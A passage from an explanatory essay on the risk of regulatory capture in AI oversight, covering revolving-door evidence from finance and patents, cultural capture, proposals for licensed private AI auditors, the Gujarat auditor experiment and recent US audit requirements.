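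The reporting showed that fellows had access, but it did not identify a provision that a fellow had weakened or a hearing that a fellow had diverted. Carpenter and Moss would want to see such evidence before anyone called it capture. The later fight over SB 1047 in California also casts doubt on one part of the charge, because people worried about long-term risks backed the bill and large AI companies fought it. The part about attention is harder to dismiss, because a Senate office that spends time on engineered viruses has less time for biased hiring software.

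Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Supporters see these fellows as a supply of public servants, while critics see them as a growing network.

### Does the revolving door tilt decisions?

AI safety institutes mostly hire their experts outright, often from the companies whose models they test, as in Britain. People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year, on condition that he did not lobby the British government for two years after leaving office.

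Nobody has shown that any of these moves affected a test, and there are too few of them for a statistical study. Finance has had similar staff moves for decades, and economists have measured them.

Their studies test competing predictions. A regulator who hopes for a job in industry might go easy on future employers, or might be unusually tough in order to show off the skills that a law firm or bank would pay for.

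*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, used a large number of public CVs to track American bank regulators in and out of government, and compared their moves with the number of enforcement actions in each state. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what would be expected if banks were rewarding leniency. The likely explanation is that strict rules make people who understand them more valuable, which gives regulators a different bad incentive, to prefer complicated rules. The study also found that the best-educated regulators were staying for shorter periods, which is a problem for technical capacity even if they all behave well.

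In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 of the SEC's civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They judged how hard each lawyer had fought by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal charges followed and whether the case named the chief executive. Lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally been more aggressive, but there were some signs of softer enforcement among lawyers who joined firms that defend clients against the SEC, and among those based in Washington.

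The evidence of bias is stronger for patent examiners. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents seemed to be of lower quality. Credit analysts at private rating agencies show a similar bias. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, compared the ratings of analysts who were about to change jobs with those that other agencies gave the same borrowers. The departing analysts had inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not of the other firms they covered.

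The studies count against the general claim that regulators who leave for industry have been soft on it, but they do show favouritism where one person has discretion over a future employer's case. AI testing fits that description uncomfortably well. A bank examiner can leave for any of thousands of banks, but a specialist in frontier models has only a handful of likely private employers, and has probably tested models from several of them.

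#### Influence without a job offer

People can also adopt an industry's outlook without expecting anything in return. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book. He described how regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people whose status they admire, and people they know socially. A young official who studied the same subject as the bankers, and regards them as the best in the field, may sincerely accept their view of risk.

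Officials who oversee AI could plausibly absorb the industry's assumptions, since company researchers and government testers often come from the same few laboratories and university departments. This is difficult to prove, as Kwak recognised, because an official who agrees with industry after a fair hearing looks the same from outside as one who has absorbed its assumptions.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which questions get discussed. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the industry's influence on academics, nine its control of information, and seven the status of people in the industry, which is one of Kwak's channels. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation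 that overemphasised some goals.

These are informed opinions from a small group, so the numbers measure what experts worry about rather than how often it happens. Their most common worry was that companies shape the discussion before any official makes a decision, which a rule about officials' next jobs would do little to prevent. The study recommended more expertise in government and civil society, and funding independent of industry. Dickinson sees the same danger as a reason to avoid technology-specific laws, since the largest companies are the best organised to write them. But large companies are also well placed to stop laws, which is consistent with the experts' fear of weak or absent regulation.

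### Making companies buy the checks

Private auditors offer a way around the hiring problem. The government sets the requirements for a product, and a private body with better-paid staff checks whether the product meets them. In January 2024, even Eric Schmidt, who had wanted companies to make their own rules, called for a market in AI testing companies.

#### Regulatory markets

The fullest version of the idea comes from Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical means to turn laws into tests, while industry standards leave political choices to people whom voters cannot remove. Their example is the use of AI to help make biological weapons:

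1. The government sets an outcome, such as high confidence that determined attackers cannot get a model to make them more capable of producing certain toxins.
2. It announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
3. A licensing agency, with a group of experts, decides which testing companies can achieve the outcome.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed company and pays it, and can switch to another. The testing companies compete on cost and efficiency, while the government's required outcome stays the same for all of them.
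5. The testing company attacks the developer's models, sets requirements and monitors compliance. It can also impose penalties if the law allows.
6. The government checks the testing companies' results, and suspends or revokes the licence of any that fall short.

The system could also work across borders without a treaty. Countries would license whichever private regulators they trusted, and a developer could enter several markets by satisfying one regulator that all of them had licensed.

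Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a testing company may help a customer cheat in order to keep its business. They cite the credit rating agencies, which faced no formal government oversight before the 2008 crisis, and Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice after the aviation regulator had relied heavily on the company to certify its own aircraft. The government would still need its own experts to judge the private regulators, so the hiring problem would shrink but not disappear.

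They also concede that the market needs enough customers, which is a serious difficulty for frontier AI. If six developers shared three testing companies equally, each tester would have two clients, and losing one would cost it half its income. A client's threat to leave would therefore put heavy pressure on the tester.

#### A voluntary version

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adapts the idea so that companies choose whether to take part. Dean Ball, who afterwards worked on AI policy in the White House, proposed these steps:

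1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private governance bodies with technical and legal credibility and demonstrated independence from the industry.
2. A developer that opts in must meet the standards of one of these bodies, which audits it every year.
3. In return, nobody can sue the developer for negligence or other ordinary civil wrongs when a customer misuses its model to cause harm.
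4. The developer loses this protection if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.
5. The commission regularly audits and relicenses the private bodies, and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

Revoking a licence would remove the legal protection of every developer that the private body had certified. Ball intends this to stop companies from choosing the most lenient body, because even careful developers would lose their protection if another client's disaster led to a revocation. But the commission might be reluctant to revoke a licence, because doing so would punish companies that had done nothing wrong, and the largest of them would lobby hard against it.

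Ball applies to courts the argument that regulators do not understand the technology. He wants to limit lawsuits because "judges and juries with no particular expertise" would otherwise write the first real standards for AI. Dickinson, who is just as wary of special regulators, wants to leave AI largely to the courts. Judges learn from expert witnesses, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that an auditor working by agreement might never see. Under Ball's plan, someone harmed by a customer's misuse of AI would give up most of the right to sue in exchange for a certificate that the victim had no part in negotiating.

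He recognises that the private bodies would need people from the AI industry, some of whom would own shares in AI companies. He suggests making them sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the bodies' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience.

#### Who picks the auditor

Unusually good experimental evidence supports the objection that auditors depend on the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the existing system, auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were usually higher.

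For a random half of the plants, the researchers and the state regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors did not need better training to give honest results, and they were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution.

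The method is harder to apply to AI. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring the same chimney, but two competent teams may get different results from the same AI model because they tried different attacks. Regulators could still assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers.

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had proposed a similar requirement in SB 1047 but left it out of SB 53.

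The federal version is voluntary and much faster. It follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments signed with President Trump in September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will also be the auditors' customers, which is what caused the trouble in Gujarat.

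### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Cooling-off periods, which stop people from taking certain jobs or lobbying for a time after they leave, make most sense when they are narrow. The patent and credit-rating studies found that people favoured particular future employers, so it could be reasonable to make a tester wait a year before joining a company whose model they had just examined. A ban on working anywhere in the industry would be harder to justify, because the banking and SEC studies found little general harm and a ban would put off recruits. Energy Department officials told GAO that candidates had turned down temporary posts because of restrictions on what they could do afterwards.

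Officials may be able to avoid such a rule if it depends on their pay. American law imposes an extra one-year restriction on officials whose pay is above a set level. In *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found a cluster of salaries just below that level in federal payroll records, which suggests that some officials were giving up pay to keep more job options open. Tying the restriction to the cases an official handled would remove that way around it.

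Cooling-off periods cannot work for people on loan, who go straight back to their employer. They need to stay out of decisions that affect that employer, and their colleagues need to know which decisions those are. The National Science Foundation had a disclosure form, but the officer was able to handle grants without completing it. A government could refuse to give borrowed staff any cases until they had completed the form, as the NSF Office of Inspector General recommended. It could also publish their employers, funders and relevant shareholdings. Publication would have made the Horizon dispute less of a scandal, since the reporters' main discovery was who was paying. It costs little, though there is less direct evidence that it changes decisions.

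The evidence for mixed teams is stronger. In many American states, federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same bank on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two judged the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often. The economists found no sign that the prospect of jobs in banking explained the states' leniency, which seemed to come partly from concern for the local economy and partly from having fewer resources. A testing body could similarly rotate its teams and pair former company researchers with people from universities or the security services. The economists found the bank supervisors' differences by comparing both sets of ratings, so the testing body would need to keep each team's findings separately, including those that disagreed.
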